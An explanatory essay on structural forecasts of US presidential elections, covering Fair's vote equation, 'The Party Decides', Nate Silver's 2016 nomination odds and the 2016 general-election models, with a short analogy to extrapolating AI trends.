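# Why structural election forecasts failed, and what that means for forecasting AI

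## What a structural forecast is and how one is made

A structural forecast predicts an outcome from a few background conditions and their past statistical relationship to it. Economists and political scientists in the United States have used the method since the 1970s to predict presidential elections, usually months ahead. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) reason similarly when they extend past trends in computing power and measured ability. The election forecasters have the longer record, and it includes some well-known misses. The leading account of how parties choose their nominees failed in 2016, when the Republicans picked Donald Trump. Most of the published equations for that year's general election came close on the national vote, but they did not cover the state-by-state contest that made Trump president.

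A structural forecast predicts an election result from background conditions, which election forecasters call fundamentals, rather than from polls of how people will vote. The usual fundamentals are economic growth, the president's approval rating and the time the president's party has spent in office. *Are election results more unpredictable?* (2019), a journal article that tests structural models, describes them as using these variables to predict a result several months before Election Day. Lewis-Beck, Kenny and colleagues (2025), in *Election forecasting*, rate the models on lead time, parsimony and transparency as well as accuracy.

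### How Americans choose a president

Each party first picks a nominee. During the election year, the states hold primaries (elections) and caucuses (party meetings), whose results largely determine how many delegates each candidate has at the party's national convention in the summer. Usually one candidate arrives with a majority of the delegates, and the convention formally nominates that candidate. The Election Assistance Commission's *Presidential Elections* (2025) traces this system to the unrest at the 1968 Democratic convention. Before then, party insiders settled nominations largely in private.

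In November, the voters of each state formally choose electors, and the 538 electors, who together form the Electoral College, choose the president. A candidate needs 270 of them to win. As the federal government's guide *Electoral College* explains, 48 states and Washington, D.C. give all their electors to whoever gets the most votes there. (Maine and Nebraska give two to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district.) A candidate can therefore win the most votes in the country and lose the presidency, as happened in 2000 and 2016.

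Most structural models predict the national two-party vote, which is a candidate's share of the votes cast for the Democrat and the Republican only. This can differ greatly from the candidate's share of all votes. Economist Writing Every Day's *A Simple Presidential Election Model, Using Three Economic Variables* (2024) points out that Bill Clinton won in 1992 and 1996 with less than half of all votes. His two-party share in 1996 was 54.7%. Forecasters prefer the national figure because it better measures what voters as a whole want, but a forecast of it can be right even when the favorite loses the election.

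### Fitting an equation to past elections

A forecaster starts with a theory, nearly always some version of the idea that voters hold the president's party responsible for how things are going. The forecaster then picks a few measures of how things are going, collects them for every past election with usable data, and fits an equation. The data begin around 1948 for models that use opinion polls, but purely economic models can go back further.

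Suppose that only growth mattered. Each past election then supplies two numbers: the growth rate of the economy in the election year and the share of the vote that went to the president's party. Regression, the standard statistical tool here, finds the straight line through those points that makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. A set of teaching slides, *Ray Fair*, does this for the 26 elections from 1916 to 2016 and arrives at

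incumbent party's two-party share = 50.8 + 0.88 × growth

Each extra percentage point of growth is associated with nearly 0.9 points more of the vote. The slides include a bootstrap check of how precisely 26 elections determine that slope. It draws 26 elections at random from the list, allowing repeats, fits the line again, and repeats this a thousand times. In the few results shown, the slope ranges from 0.62 to 1.29.

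Forecasters add further predictors the same way, each with its own coefficient. *Trial-Heat Forecasts of the Presidential Vote* (Campbell and Wink 1990) refits successive versions of one model to the eleven elections from 1948 to 1988. The president's approval rating in May alone explained about half the variation in the vote. Adding economic growth in the second quarter raised that to about 70%, with an average miss of 2.5 points. In 1988 the political scientist Alan Abramowitz had added a marker for parties that had held the White House for two terms or more, on the theory that voters then feel it is time for a change. That version explained more than 90% of the variation in the elections from 1948 to 1984, with an average miss of 1.2 points, and adding the 1988 result barely weakened it.

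Once the coefficients are estimated, the forecaster plugs in this year's values to get a prediction. The size of the equation's past misses shows how much to trust it. For example, Abramowitz's forecast for the Center for Politics (2020) predicted electoral votes from a single variable, the president's net approval (approval minus disapproval) in late June. The equation predicted 290 electoral votes for an incumbent with a net approval of zero, plus 4.7 for each point of net approval. Trump's net approval was −15, so the equation predicted about 219. Its standard error, roughly the typical size of its misses, was about 92. Trump needed 51 more votes than predicted to reach 270, or 0.55 of a standard error. On a bell curve, a result lands at least that far above the forecast about 29% of the time, and Abramowitz put Trump's chance at about 30%.

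The same standard error gives a prediction interval, the range in which a new outcome should fall with a stated probability. As a rule of thumb, a 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, which here means 35 to 403 electoral votes, or anything from a landslide loss to a comfortable win. The true interval is wider because the coefficients are also estimates, based on a handful of elections.

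A model also has to beat a naive forecast, a rule that requires no knowledge, such as "each party gets 50%". This is harder than it sounds in presidential elections. Based on the vote shares in the teaching slides, the 50% rule would have missed by an average of only 2.2 points in the six elections from 1996 to 2016.

### A good fit and a good forecast

An equation that matches past elections closely may still predict badly. Adding a predictor improves the fit, or at least doesn't worsen it, even if the predictor has nothing to do with voting. An equation with eleven free coefficients, fitted to eleven elections, would normally reproduce every past result exactly and be useless for predicting the twelfth. This problem, called overfitting, occurs when a model is shaped to accidents of past data, so that it fits the past better than it predicts the future. Presidential elections happen only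 every four years, so forecasters have little data with which to detect overfitting.

Campbell and Wink checked for overfitting by leaving out one election at a time, refitting the equation to the other ten, and predicting the one left out. Their preferred equation combined early-September polls with second-quarter economic growth. When fitted to all eleven elections, it had an average error of about 1 point, compared with 1.1 points on the elections left out.

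That result is reassuring, but less than it looks, because Campbell and Wink chose early September after comparing polls from six stages of the campaign. All eleven elections informed that choice, and holding one back does not undo it, so only a forecast published before the vote is a test free of hindsight. In Campbell and Wink's favor, Michael Lewis-Beck and Tom Rice had already arrived at the same timing from the elections up to 1980, and their equation based on it missed Ronald Reagan's 1984 vote by only 1.3 points.

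Statistical agencies revise growth figures for years after first publishing them, so a model that "predicts" the 1976 election from today's figures uses information nobody had at the time. Campbell and Wink therefore used the earliest published figures wherever they could.

### The main families of model

The oldest family of structural models still in regular use relies on the economy. Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, published the first version of his presidential vote equation in 1978 and has issued forecasts with it since 1980. The equation uses no polling data, only economic measurements and a few terms for which party holds the White House and for how long. Fair remarks in *Vote Equations* that the link between the economy and voting seems obvious now but did not in the 1970s.

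Other models add the president's popularity. The simplest of them, *The Political Economy Model* (2024) by Charles Tien and Michael Lewis-Beck, predicts the vote of the president's party from only presidential popularity and economic growth. Abramowitz's "time for change" model uses the president's approval in late June or early July, second-quarter growth and the time-in-office marker. His *Will Time for Change Mean Time for Trump?* reports that by 2016 the model had picked the winner of the national popular vote in every election since 1988, with a forecast ready in late July.

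Campbell and Wink objected that none of these inputs measures what voters think of the actual candidates. If Reagan had won the 1976 Republican nomination instead of Gerald Ford, they asked, would voters have rewarded or punished him for Ford's record? They therefore added a poll that names both candidates, and Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien have also combined economic indicators with polls. Early polls are poor forecasts until they are adjusted by regression. From 1948 to 1988, June polls taken at face value missed the final vote by nearly 8 points on average, and regression cut that to 3.4. The regression is fitted to past campaigns, in which early leads shrank, so in the early-September version a candidate who gains 10 points in the polls gains only about 5 in the forecast.

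Helmut Norpoth of Stony Brook University instead uses the results of early primaries, because he thinks a party's enthusiasm for its candidate in the winter helps predict the result in November. His model gave Joe Biden a 75% chance of re-election in 2024, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Primary Model Gives President Biden 75 Per Cent Chance for Victory* (2024). Biden later left the race, and a forecast based on one candidate's primaries is of little use when the party runs another.

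### Fair's equation, worked for 2016

The version of Fair's equation that appears in PollyVote's *Fair’s presidential vote equation*, a page from a project that combines election forecasts, simplifies to

V = 48.06 + I × (0.21 + 0.673 G − 0.721 P + 0.792 Z) + 2.25 DPER − 3.76 DUR + 3.25 WAR

V is the Democratic share of the two-party vote, in percent. The table defines the other symbols and works through the 2016 election, with inputs from the teaching slides, which use Fair's variables.

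| Symbol | Meaning | 2016 value | Effect on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Starting point | n/a | 48.06 |
| I | 1 if the president is a Democrat, −1 if a Republican | 1 | +0.21 |
| G | Growth in real GDP (economic output after inflation) per person in the first three quarters of the election year, annual rate | 1.97 | +1.33 |
| P | Inflation over the first 15 quarters of the president's term, annual rate | 1.37 | −0.99 |
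| Z | Number of those 15 quarters in which growth per person exceeded 3.2% a year | 3 | +2.38 |
| DPER | 1 if a Democratic president is running again, −1 if a Republican one is, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DUR | 0 after one term in office; 1 after two Democratic terms in a row, 1.25 after three, 1.5 after four; negative for Republicans | 1 | −3.76 |
| WAR | 1 for the elections around the two world wars (1920, 1944 and 1948 among presidential years), otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

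The total is 47.2%. The equation multiplies the economic terms by I, which is −1 under a Republican president, so strong growth then lowers the Democratic share. In 2016 the economy added about 2.7 points to the predicted share for Hillary Clinton, the Democratic nominee, and Barack Obama's eight years in office subtracted 3.8. Clinton's actual share was 51.1%, 3.9 points above the prediction.

This 47.2% is a fit made afterwards, however, and Fair's forecast at the time was further off. An economics blog post from that May, Conversable Economist's *Ray Fair* (2016), gives the equation as it then stood. With the terms already known for 2016 folded into the constant, it read

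V = 42.39 + 0.667 G − 0.690 P + 0.968 Z

In late April Fair expected growth of 0.87, inflation of 1.28 and three strong quarters. Those values give 44.99%, which is 6.1 points below the result. Putting the final figures into the 2016 equation raises its prediction to 45.7%, which explains part of the gap between the forecast and the later fit. The remaining 1.6 points come from new coefficients. Fair re-estimates the equation after every election, so the data behind the later version almost certainly included the 2016 result.

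Fair gives the standard error as about 3 points. With that error, a forecast of 45% gave Clinton roughly a one-in-twenty chance of winning a majority of the two-party vote, which he did. A single miss of that size does not refute an equation, but the 50% rule missed by 1.1 points.

Some of the equation's details may also be overfitted. The theory that voters reward prosperity does not explain why a strong quarter should begin at 3.2% growth, or why a third term in office should count as 1.25. But Fair has not changed the equation since before the 1992 election, except to re-estimate its coefficients, so every forecast since then has tested a design chosen before the result was known.

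### The same inference applied to AI

Extending a trend in AI ability relies on the same kind of reasoning. The forecaster plots the measured ability of past systems against their release dates, or against the amount of computation used to train them, fits a line, and reads off a value for some future year. In May 2016, Conversable Economist asked whether a correlation that had held over about a century of elections would hold for one more. Anyone who extends an AI trend has to answer the same question with a much shorter record.

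## The 2016 Republican nomination and the theory that party leaders decide

Nominations are harder to forecast than general elections because most voters follow their party in November, but in a primary all the candidates belong to the same party. In 2015 many journalists and scholars therefore relied on a theory about party leaders. *The Party Decides*, a 2008 book by the political scientists Marty Cohen, David Karol, Hans Noel and John Zaller, argues that these leaders usually settle on a candidate before the voting begins, and that this candidate usually wins. Republican leaders did not want Trump, so most forecasters dismissed his chances.

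### The argument of The Party Decides

The book responds to an earlier prediction by the political scientist Nelson Polsby, which Noel (2018) recounts in *The activists decide*. Polsby expected the reforms that followed the 1968 Democratic convention to favor candidates with an intense but narrow following. Such a candidate could win early states with a plurality (more votes than anyone else, but less than half) and use the attention to survive into later ones. The old conventions could settle on someone who was many people's second choice and acceptable to nearly everyone, but Polsby doubted that such a candidate could win a series of primaries.

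The first contests under the new rules fit Polsby's view. Party leaders had not overwhelmingly favored George McGovern or Jimmy Carter, the Democratic nominees in 1972 and 1976. But from 1980 until about 2004, both parties nominated the sort of broadly acceptable candidate that Polsby thought they could no longer get. Cohen and his co-authors explain this with four linked claims.

In this theory, party leaders want a nominee who can win in November and whom all the main groups in the party can accept. These leaders include officeholders and the activists and interest groups who work with them.

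Next, the leaders coordinate during the invisible primary, the contest for their support in the year before the first nomination votes. Without anyone convening them, they assess the candidates, talk to one another and announce endorsements. Each endorsement gives the other leaders an idea of where the party is heading.

Their support then affects the result. Possible candidates who get no encouragement stay out of the race. Activists take the cue and work for the favored campaign, and donors give it money. Loyal party voters learn which candidate the party trusts. Cohen and his co-authors regard these effects as nudges that may not always be enough to decide the nomination.

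If this is right, endorsements made before the first vote should predict the winner. To test that, the authors searched national and local newspapers for every endorsement they could find and gave more weight to endorsers with more power in the party.

One objection is that leaders may simply back whoever is going to win, so endorsements would predict the nominee without influencing anything. *The Party Decides* presents evidence that polls did not drive the endorsements. It also reports that voters who identified with the party divided among the candidates in roughly the same proportions as the endorsements did, while independents did not. This would be expected if leaders' signals reached mainly loyal voters, though leaders and loyal voters may also just like the same people.

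### How good the evidence was

The book's data cover the contests from 1980 to 2004. Noel later extended them to 2016, for a total of 15 contests, and picked out five in which the leaders failed to unite behind one candidate. The table combines that list with Noel's charts of who had the most endorsements.

| Contests | Leaders mostly united | Leaders split |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–2004 | 8 contests; the endorsement leader won all 8 | 2 contests (Democrats 1988, 2004); the endorsement leader won 1 |
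| 2008–2016 | 2 contests; the endorsement leader won both | 3 contests (Democrats 2008, Republicans 2008 and 2016); the endorsement leader won none |

In all ten contests where party leaders mostly agreed on a candidate, that candidate won the nomination. This supports the claim that if leaders agree, their choice gets the nomination. But a forecaster also needs to know whether they will agree, and the period the book covers was a misleading guide to that. Leaders mostly agreed in eight of the ten contests in that period, but in only two of the next five.

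By 2016, the reformed nomination system had produced only 18 contested nominations, so nobody had many cases to learn from. In slides about the 2016 race, titled *The Party Decides* like the book, Noel raises the possibility that party leaders had just had an easy time since 1976.

### The 2016 contests

The theory correctly predicted the Democratic nominee. Hillary Clinton received 94% of the early endorsements and won the nomination, although Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont with few endorsements, took more than 40% of the vote.

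Republican leaders never chose a candidate. Most of the party's elected officials endorsed nobody, according to the political science site Good Authority (2024), and those who did endorse were divided. Jeb Bush, Scott Walker and Marco Rubio seemed like candidates leaders might settle on, yet none of them had a governor's endorsement before the Iowa caucuses. Ted Cruz, a senator who had made little effort to befriend his colleagues, led Noel's tally, and Trump came ninth of the ten Republicans listed.

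Trump still won, though without a majority of the votes. When his last rival quit in early May, he had 40% of the votes cast and 53% of the delegates. Many Republican contests gave the leading candidate more than a proportional share of the delegates, and because his opponents split the rest of the vote, Trump's plurality was enough. This was much how Polsby had said a factional candidate would win.

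In July 2015, Noel wrote that Trump had "literally no chance of winning". Trump led some polls with about 20%, but Noel argued that the party hated him and that, even on the weakest reading of the book, party leaders had enough power to stop him.

### Which claim failed

In a 2016 article, the four authors conceded that 24 years of history had misled them. They blamed new political media, a flood of early money and conflict between party factions. Factional conflict can make it harder for leaders to agree. New media and early money call into question the book's assumption that the invisible primary was a fairly closed setting in which insiders controlled most of what a candidate needed.

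The best-supported explanation is that party leaders failed to coordinate. Noel traces the failure to the Tea Party, the conservative movement that grew up after George W. Bush's presidency. It disliked Jeb Bush, and the party establishment disliked Cruz. Rubio had ties to both sides and was the natural compromise. The factions had accepted such candidates in earlier contests, but by 2016 they also disagreed about whether to compromise at all.

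This does not excuse the forecast, though. Noel's July prediction required only that leaders could block a candidate most of them opposed, even if they did not agree on a favorite, and they could not. So the claim about influence also looks weaker than the book suggested. Noel's defense is that activists and voters need a clear signal, and the Republicans sent none. Voters have little to act on when a party objects to one candidate but splits its support among many others.

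The Huffington Post and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 500 activists from each party on three occasions between July 2015 and January 2016. The activists had all done serious campaign work or held a party or public position. Republican activists, like the leaders, did not unite behind anyone, but they were friendlier to Trump and much cooler on Bush than the endorsers were. Democratic activists mostly followed their leaders to Clinton, though they supported Sanders more than the leaders did. Leaders seem to have more influence when they agree, but as Noel says, two contests are too few to test this.

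Changes in media and campaign finance probably mattered too. Trump could reach voters through television and social media without the party's help, and rich donors could keep other candidates in the race after party leaders had lost interest in them. But the Democrats had the same media and campaign finance law, and their leaders' choice still won. An outsider could win under these new conditions because the Republicans were split.

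Two commentators suggested that the theory had helped cause its own failure. Noel's slides quote the political scientist Dan Drezner, who guessed that Republican decision-makers had read the same analyses as everybody else and concluded that they need not do anything about Trump. The journalist Matt Yglesias similarly argued that the prediction needed a little panic to come true. Neither could show that this happened, but the same thing could happen to any forecast whose outcome depends on a few people who read it, including forecasts of what AI companies will build.

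### Nate Silver's odds

Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, was the country's best-known poll aggregator, a forecaster who combines many opinion polls. In August 2015 he put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2%. In November, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he told the media to stop panicking over Trump's polls and put the odds above zero but "(considerably) less than 20 percent". By early January his estimate was 12 or 13%.

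None of these numbers came from a statistical model. Silver admitted in May 2016 that they were "subjective odds" turned into percentages. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver did not build a model because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and the data are patchy.

Silver did argue for discounting the polls, in an interview first broadcast in December 2015 and later repeated by WNYC Studios. Self-declared Republicans were about a quarter of the public, he said, so a quarter of their vote came to only 6 or 8% of Americans. He added that this many people will say almost anything to a pollster, including that the moon landings were staged. But the same arithmetic shrinks the other Republican candidates' support by the same factor, and Trump needed to beat only them to win the nomination.

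Early polls can mislead. Rudy Giuliani led the national Republican polls in 2007 but won no primaries. Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist and one of Silver's sharpest critics, accepted that doubting Trump was reasonable at first. In *Did data journalism lose* (2016), published on his poll-aggregation site, the Princeton Election Consortium, he wrote that in July 2015 Trump's popularity could still have proved short-lived. Wang thought that by January Trump had lasted long enough for the delegate rules to work in his favor, and that by early February his nomination was close to inevitable.

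The error was therefore mostly one of slow updating. In *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, published ten days before the Iowa caucuses, Wang (2016) argued that analysts who had committed themselves to *The Party Decides* found it hard to accept what the polls were showing. He added that models built on decades-long trends are useful only while the trends continue. Wang had some sympathy for these analysts because he had missed the Republican wave of 2014 himself.

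In his post-mortem Silver proposed a better starting estimate of 10 to 12%. The calculation behind it is short. Take earlier candidates who resembled Trump, of whom there were six or eight depending on whom one counts, and none of whom won. If one begins by treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after *s* successes in *n* tries the estimate becomes

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in eight tries that is 1/10, and with none in six it is 1/8.

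The formula does not show how much its result depends on the starting point. One of Wang's readers remarked that in a field of about 16 candidates, a forecaster might as well have started from one chance in 16. If that starting point counts for as much as 16 past cases, eight further cases without a success lower the estimate to 1/24, or about 4%. Eight cases are too few to settle whether 4% or 10% is the better number. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, objected to the revision for this reason. He wrote that it gave an impression of rigor, and he doubted that Silver would have made it if Trump had lost.

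### Six hurdles at 50% each

Silver's 2% came from an article called "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Trump would have to survive the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the convention. Silver gave him at best an even chance at each. Six even chances multiplied together make

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/64, or about 1.6%

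Multiplying the 50% chances is correct only if the hurdles are independent, or if each 50% already assumes that Trump has cleared the earlier hurdles. Otherwise, the calculation ignores that clearing one hurdle is evidence about the next. A candidate who survives heightened scrutiny is probably more likely to clear later hurdles too.

A small invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that Trump was either a durable candidate or a fragile one, with equal probability. A durable candidate clears each hurdle with a chance of 90%, a fragile one with a chance of 10%. Seen from the start, each hurdle still looks like an even chance, because half of 90% plus half of 10% is 50%. But the chance of clearing all six is

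0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%

| Chance at each hurdle | Clears all six | Clears the last two, having cleared four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% whatever kind of candidate he is | 1.6% | 25% |
| 70% if durable, 30% if fragile | 5.9% | 48% |
| 90% if durable, 10% if fragile | 27% | 81% |

By late March 2016 Trump had cleared the first four hurdles, and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, compared with 25% in the last column. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a web article about this style of argument, treats that gap as the main evidence against Silver. Even if Silver was justified in starting with a low estimate, he was wrong to assume that Trump would still have only a 50% chance at each of the last two hurdles after clearing four.

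The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the fallacy in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*. He argues that one can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough stages, because people tend to give each stage a middling probability. People can know the rule for conditional probabilities and still make this mistake, because it is hard to imagine in advance how much a surprising success would change their minds. Some stages may also turn out to be unnecessary, as the convention fight did when Trump won a majority of the delegates.

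Dependence can also lower the odds. If each Trump victory had frightened the other Republicans into uniting, clearing the early hurdles would have made the later ones harder, and the true figure could have been below 1.6%. *The Party Decides* led people to expect more or less that. Silver's article gave no argument about which way the dependence ran. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from NECSI, an institute that studies complex systems, complains more broadly that statisticians assume independence because it makes the calculations possible.

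### The statistical models

Silver thought there was too little history for a formal model, but some political scientists had built them anyway. After the primaries, Dowdle, Adkins and colleagues (2016) examined what such models would have shown. *Forecasting Presidential Nominations in 2016* used regressions on each candidate's resources before the voting and on early wins and losses, and these identified both Clinton and Trump as the nominees. The article appeared in October 2016, five months after Trump's last rival quit, so it was not strictly a forecast. But its models followed designs from studies of earlier contests, which limited the room for hindsight.

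A later version from the research group of Andrew Dowdle, Randall Adkins, Karen Sebold and Wayne Steger predicts each candidate's share of the primary vote from four figures available by the end of the year before the primaries: standing in national polls, share of endorsements by the party's governors, senators and House members, share of campaign spending, and share of the cash left over. These explain about 61% of the variation between candidates, but only polls and endorsements have a clear effect. Cash in hand mattered in the group's earlier versions but no longer does, perhaps because candidates can now raise money online very quickly.

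This equation picks the winner of the primary vote in 13 of 16 open contests from 1980 to 2024. It wrongly picks Jesse Jackson in 1988, Howard Dean in 2004 and Giuliani in 2008. However, the researchers had fitted it to 15 of the 16 contests, including Trump's first nomination, so only 2024 was a real test. The 13 correct picks also include Clinton in 2008, who led the total primary vote (if Florida's disputed primary counts) but lost the nomination to Barack Obama.

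By that measure, picking the candidate with the most endorsements in Noel's tally would have been right in 11 of the 14 open contests (those in which no president was seeking renomination) from 1980 to 2016. The equation, which also uses polls and money, was right in 11 as well. Adding polls and money corrected the prediction for the 2016 Republican contest but made the one for the 1988 Democratic contest wrong.

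### 2020: the Democrats unite late

FiveThirtyEight had a formal model for the next open contest, based on polls, endorsements and other indicators. When the site launched its forecast in early 2020, it gave Joe Biden a 42% chance of winning a majority of the delegates chosen in primaries and caucuses, ahead of Sanders at 22%, Elizabeth Warren at 12% and Pete Buttigieg at 9%, Good Morning America reported. Biden then came fourth in Iowa. George Washington University's *New Model Blending Twitter Data with Funding and Endorsements Predicts Biden Win* (2020) had described a model that predicted he would win there.

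Biden then won South Carolina on February 29, helped by the endorsement of Jim Clyburn, the state's most senior Black politician. Buttigieg and Amy Klobuchar dropped out and endorsed Biden before the large round of primaries on March 3, and he won most of them. In *Our Takeaways from the Salvatori Center Symposium*, Steven Teles and Robert Saldin (2020) contrast this with 2016. Many Democratic leaders thought Sanders too radical, and they were able to act together as Republicans had not been. Teles and Saldin suspect that older Black voters in the South made the difference by giving party leaders a large constituency ready to rally behind a safer choice. They caution that two cases are too few to support a theory.

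Biden's 2020 nomination partly supports *The Party Decides*. Party leaders wanted a broadly acceptable nominee, they coordinated, and voters followed. But the leaders coordinated publicly, within a few days, after four states had voted. Under the theory, this should have happened during the invisible primary. Biden also had the most early endorsements, so a forecaster who trusted them would have been right, and would have done worse by updating on the early results. Adding the Iowa and New Hampshire results to the Dowdle group's equation raises the share of variation it explains from 61% to 82%, but the fuller equation ranks Sanders first in 2020 and Biden third.

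### 2024: Trump renominated, Biden replaced

In 2024, Trump's second open contest, the indicators agreed. By the Iowa caucuses, 54% of Republican governors, senators and House members had endorsed a candidate, and 48% had endorsed Trump, nearly nine in ten of those who endorsed anyone. Good Authority compares his dominance with George W. Bush's in 2000 and concludes that this time the party did decide. The Dowdle group's pre-voting equation predicted that Trump would take 73% of the primary vote, and he took 77%. The version that included Iowa and New Hampshire again did worse, predicting 89%.

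Trump's 2024 nomination was a success for the forecasts but a weak test of the theory behind them. He was a former president who led the polls throughout, so a model based on polls alone would also have picked him. In late 2022 he averaged only 43% in Republican polls, and several governors and senators thought him beatable enough to run against him. His support rose during 2023 despite criminal indictments, and the officials who endorsed him may have been guiding Republican voters or following them. The 2016 result suggests they were following, because voters chose Trump that year without the officials' backing.

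The Democratic contest went the other way. Biden won the primaries with little opposition, did badly in a televised debate with Trump in June, and left the race on July 21 under pressure from his own party. Brookings' *How did Kamala Harris wrap up the Democratic nomination in 32 hours* reports that his withdrawal became known at 2 p.m. that day, and that by 9:48 the next evening Vice President Harris had the support of enough convention delegates to win.

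The speed fits the book's account of what leaders want. *Biden Decides to Drop Out*, a post in the political science newsletter Honest Graft, argued at the time that officials backed Harris because they feared delay and infighting and she was the obvious heir whom every wing of the party could accept, not because they suddenly thought her a brilliant candidate. *The Inverted Congressional Coalitions Behind Biden's 2024 Withdrawal and Harris's Nomination* (2026) tracks when 263 Democratic members of Congress called for Biden to withdraw and when they endorsed Harris. It finds that members shared a goal in removing Biden, since his falling polls explain the calls for him to go and their own electoral risks do not. Individual circumstances shaped how quickly they endorsed Harris, and the fastest were closer to the Biden administration, in safer seats or not up for election that year.

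Two months earlier, Republican leaders had rallied to Trump after a New York jury convicted him of felonies. So in the same summer, Republican leaders stood by the result of their primaries while Democratic leaders overrode theirs. The Democrats' choice was closer to the old convention system than to anything in the book's data, because the leaders did not need primary voters to follow their signal. The statistical models produced no forecast because they leave out contests with a sitting president, on the grounds that no president in the modern era had lost renomination.

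## The 2016 general election: close on votes, silent on the winner

Trump's victory in November surprised most forecasters again. The forecasts that made Hillary Clinton a near-certain winner came mostly from poll aggregators in the last days of the campaign. Most of the structural models, published months earlier, came within a point or so of her share of the national vote, but almost none of them forecast the Electoral College, which Trump won. Many people still concluded from his victory that the election models had failed.

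### The eleven published forecasts

The journal *PS: Political Science & Politics* publishes a collection of forecasts before each presidential election. Tien and Lewis-Beck (2016), in *In forecasting the 2016 election result, modelers had a good year*, compared the eleven in the 2016 collection with Clinton's share of the two-party vote, which stood at 51.0% in early December. (The final figure was 51.1%.)

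| Forecaster and model | Uses polls of Clinton against Trump | Days before the election | Clinton's predicted share | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Beck and Tien, political economy | No | 74 | 51.0% | 0.0 |
| Campbell, convention bump and economy | Yes | 74 | 51.2% | +0.2 |
| Campbell, September polls and economy | Yes | 60 | 50.7% | −0.3 |
| Lockerbie, economic expectations | No | 133 | 50.4% | −0.6 |
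| Wlezien and Erikson, before the conventions | Yes | 148 | 51.8% | +0.8 |
| Jerôme and Jerôme-Speziari, state by state | No | 121 | 50.1% | −0.9 |
| Wlezien and Erikson, after the conventions | Yes | 78 | 52.0% | +1.0 |
| Holbrook, national conditions and polls | Yes | 61 | 52.5% | +1.5 |
| PollyVote, an average of many forecasts | Partly | 63 | 52.7% | +1.7 |
| Abramowitz, time for change | No | 102 | 48.6% | −2.4 |
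| Norpoth, primaries | No | 246 | 47.5% | −3.5 |

Seven of the eleven forecasts came within one point of the result, which is impressive for a median lead of 78 days. The absolute errors total 12.9 points, an average of about 1.2. Always guessing 50% would have missed by 1.0, so the models as a group did slightly worse than this naive rule, though six of them beat it. The Norpoth and Abramowitz models account for the difference, and without them the average error is 0.8.

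The 50% rule does well in any close election. In 1984, when Reagan won about 59% of the two-party vote, it would have missed by 9 points. Some of the eleven model forecasts were too high and others too low, so their mean, 50.8%, was only 0.2 points off.

Tien and Lewis-Beck, who had made the exact forecast themselves, called the modelers' performance remarkable. Some of that was luck, since their equation's standard error was 2.84 points. The ranking of the closest forecasts also depends on the date of the vote count. When James Campbell assessed the forecasts a week after the election in *How Accurate Were the Political Science Forecasts of the 2016 Presidential Election?* (Sabato's Crystal Ball, 2016), Clinton had 50.5%, which made Brad Lockerbie's forecast the closest.

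Both assessments concluded that the models had beaten the polls. The last national polls gave Clinton an average of 51.8%, which was 1.3 points too high against the vote count Campbell used. Against the final count, the polling average was 0.7 points too high, a smaller error than the average model's. The models' remaining advantage was that their forecasts came months before the election.

### How much the polls contributed

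Excluding PollyVote, the five models that used polls of Clinton against Trump missed by 0.8 points on average, and the five that did not missed by 1.5. In Campbell's convention model, the poll figure was already close to the result. According to his article in Sabato's Crystal Ball, polls before the conventions gave Clinton 52.2%, the conventions moved opinion 0.4 points in her favor, and the economy grew at a weak 1.1% in the second quarter. From these figures, the model forecast 51.2% for Clinton.

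Ray Fair's equation, which uses no opinion data, was much less accurate. His forecast was not in the *PS* collection, but *Assessing the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Popular Vote Forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) reports that it had fallen from 45.0% in April to 44.0% by the last hundred days of the campaign. That was 7.1 points below the result, the largest miss among the 18 models the paper assessed. Given the equation's standard error of about 3 points, a miss that large should happen in fewer than 2% of elections. Adding Fair's forecast to the eleven published forecasts raises their average miss from 1.2 points to about 1.7.

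Fair's model had favored the Republicans since November 2014, but he had doubts before the election. History News Network's *Trump and Sanders Test Economic Model Predicting a G.O.P. Win* reproduces an article in which he told a reporter, "This year really could be different." His equation has no term for the candidates, so it would have given any Republican nominee the same 56%. Perhaps Trump was a much weaker candidate than the average Republican, or perhaps the equation lowers a party's predicted vote too much for slow growth and eight years in office. One election is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

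Economic models did not all favor Trump, however. Douglas Hibbs, who predicts the vote from income growth and war deaths, forecast 53.9% for Clinton, 2.8 points too high. So two experienced modelers, neither using opinion data, disagreed by almost ten points, the difference between a landslide defeat and a comfortable win.

Presidential approval may have captured some of what the economic figures missed. Obama was popular in 2016 although growth was slow, and the Lewis-Beck and Tien model, which combines popularity with growth, was exactly right. But Abramowitz's model, whose forecast he rejected that year, also used approval and still predicted a Trump majority, partly because the Democrats had held the presidency for two terms.

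The accurate models therefore got much of their accuracy from measures of what people already thought of the president or the candidates. This is a sensible way to forecast, but it makes the models' success weaker evidence that the economy decides elections.

Graefe and colleagues found that nine models that didn't use candidate polls gave Trump an average of 50.8% of the national vote. He lost the national vote, but a careful reader could have taken the average as a sign that the polls might be overstating Clinton's support.

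### The national vote and the presidency

Clinton won almost three million more votes than Trump and lost the Electoral College by 304 to 227. Graefe and colleagues knew of no forecast, including their own, that had anticipated this split.

Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each. If every state had shifted toward Clinton by just enough to give her those three, she would have gained 46 electoral votes and the presidency, with about 51.5% of the national two-party vote. A Democrat therefore needed roughly 51.5% of that vote to win in 2016, not 50%. Seven of the eleven published forecasts gave Clinton less than 51.5%, and five of those seven gave her more than half.

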